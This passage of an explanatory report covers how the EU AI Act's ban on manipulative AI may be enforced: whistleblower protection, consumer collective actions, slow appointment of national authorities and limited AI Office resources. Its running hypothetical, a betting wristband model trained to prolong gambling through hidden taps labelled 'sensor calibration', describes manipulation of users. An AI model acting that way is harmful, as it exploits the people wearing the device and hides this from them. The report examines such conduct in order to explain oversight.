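An employee may quickly learn what an authority would take months to discover. An engineer at the wristband company would know whether the team had trained the model to prolong betting, and perhaps who had decided to call the taps "sensor calibration".

Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true. It prohibits dismissal and other retaliation, and if a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer must prove it had another reason for its actions. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, along with a public complaints tool for systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision.

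Approved consumer organisations can take a device maker to court without waiting for an authority to act. Article 110 added the AI Act to the list of laws they can enforce through collective actions, and the 2026 amendments brought this into effect on 27 July 2026. An organisation can ask a court to stop a practice without proving that any particular consumer lost money or that the company acted intentionally. A claim for compensation is harder, because the court must still connect the wearers' losses to the breach.

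A collective action can also help claimants obtain missing evidence. If the organisation has presented the evidence it could reasonably obtain, the court can order the company to disclose more, within the limits of national procedure. The wristband company might have to produce its A/B tests even if no authority had ever asked for them.

National courts can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, so a collective action might produce the first authoritative interpretation of the ban. A case would not lead to such an interpretation if an authority settled it by having the device maker update its software.

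### Are the authorities ready?

Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may start infringement proceedings against them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of single points of contact covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. By 17 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had named both types of authority that the Act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none.

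Even countries that seem ahead can have gaps. In August, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor, although a 2025 Danish law had already named authorities under the AI Act. The article and the law may be referring to different powers. None of these counts shows how many people an authority employs, or whether any of them could test a wristband.

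If a manufacturer sells the same wristband throughout the EU, an authority in one country can require it to correct the product in every member state. A consumer group might therefore choose to complain in a country with a well-equipped, experienced authority. But a state without a single point of contact cannot refer a case to the AI Office in the normal way.

The AI Office has limited resources too. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before it gained the power to examine the most advanced general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources but do not specify a number of staff.

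In its first steps under its new powers, the Commission sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September 2026 (Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Law firm Paul Weiss reported in July that the Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators had opened investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those made with the chatbot Grok. The AI Act's ban on such images did not yet apply, so those investigations had to rest on other laws. Neither the requests nor the investigations concerned wearables or the manipulation ban.

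By early December 2026, national authorities had been able to use the Act's full investigation procedure for only four months. A case about hidden influence would probably take longer, especially if the authority had to test a device over several weeks and then obtain the company's records. Each authority must report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices it found and the measures it took. The Act does not require these reports to be public, so a manufacturer could correct a manipulative wristband without its customers learning why it had stopped tapping them.
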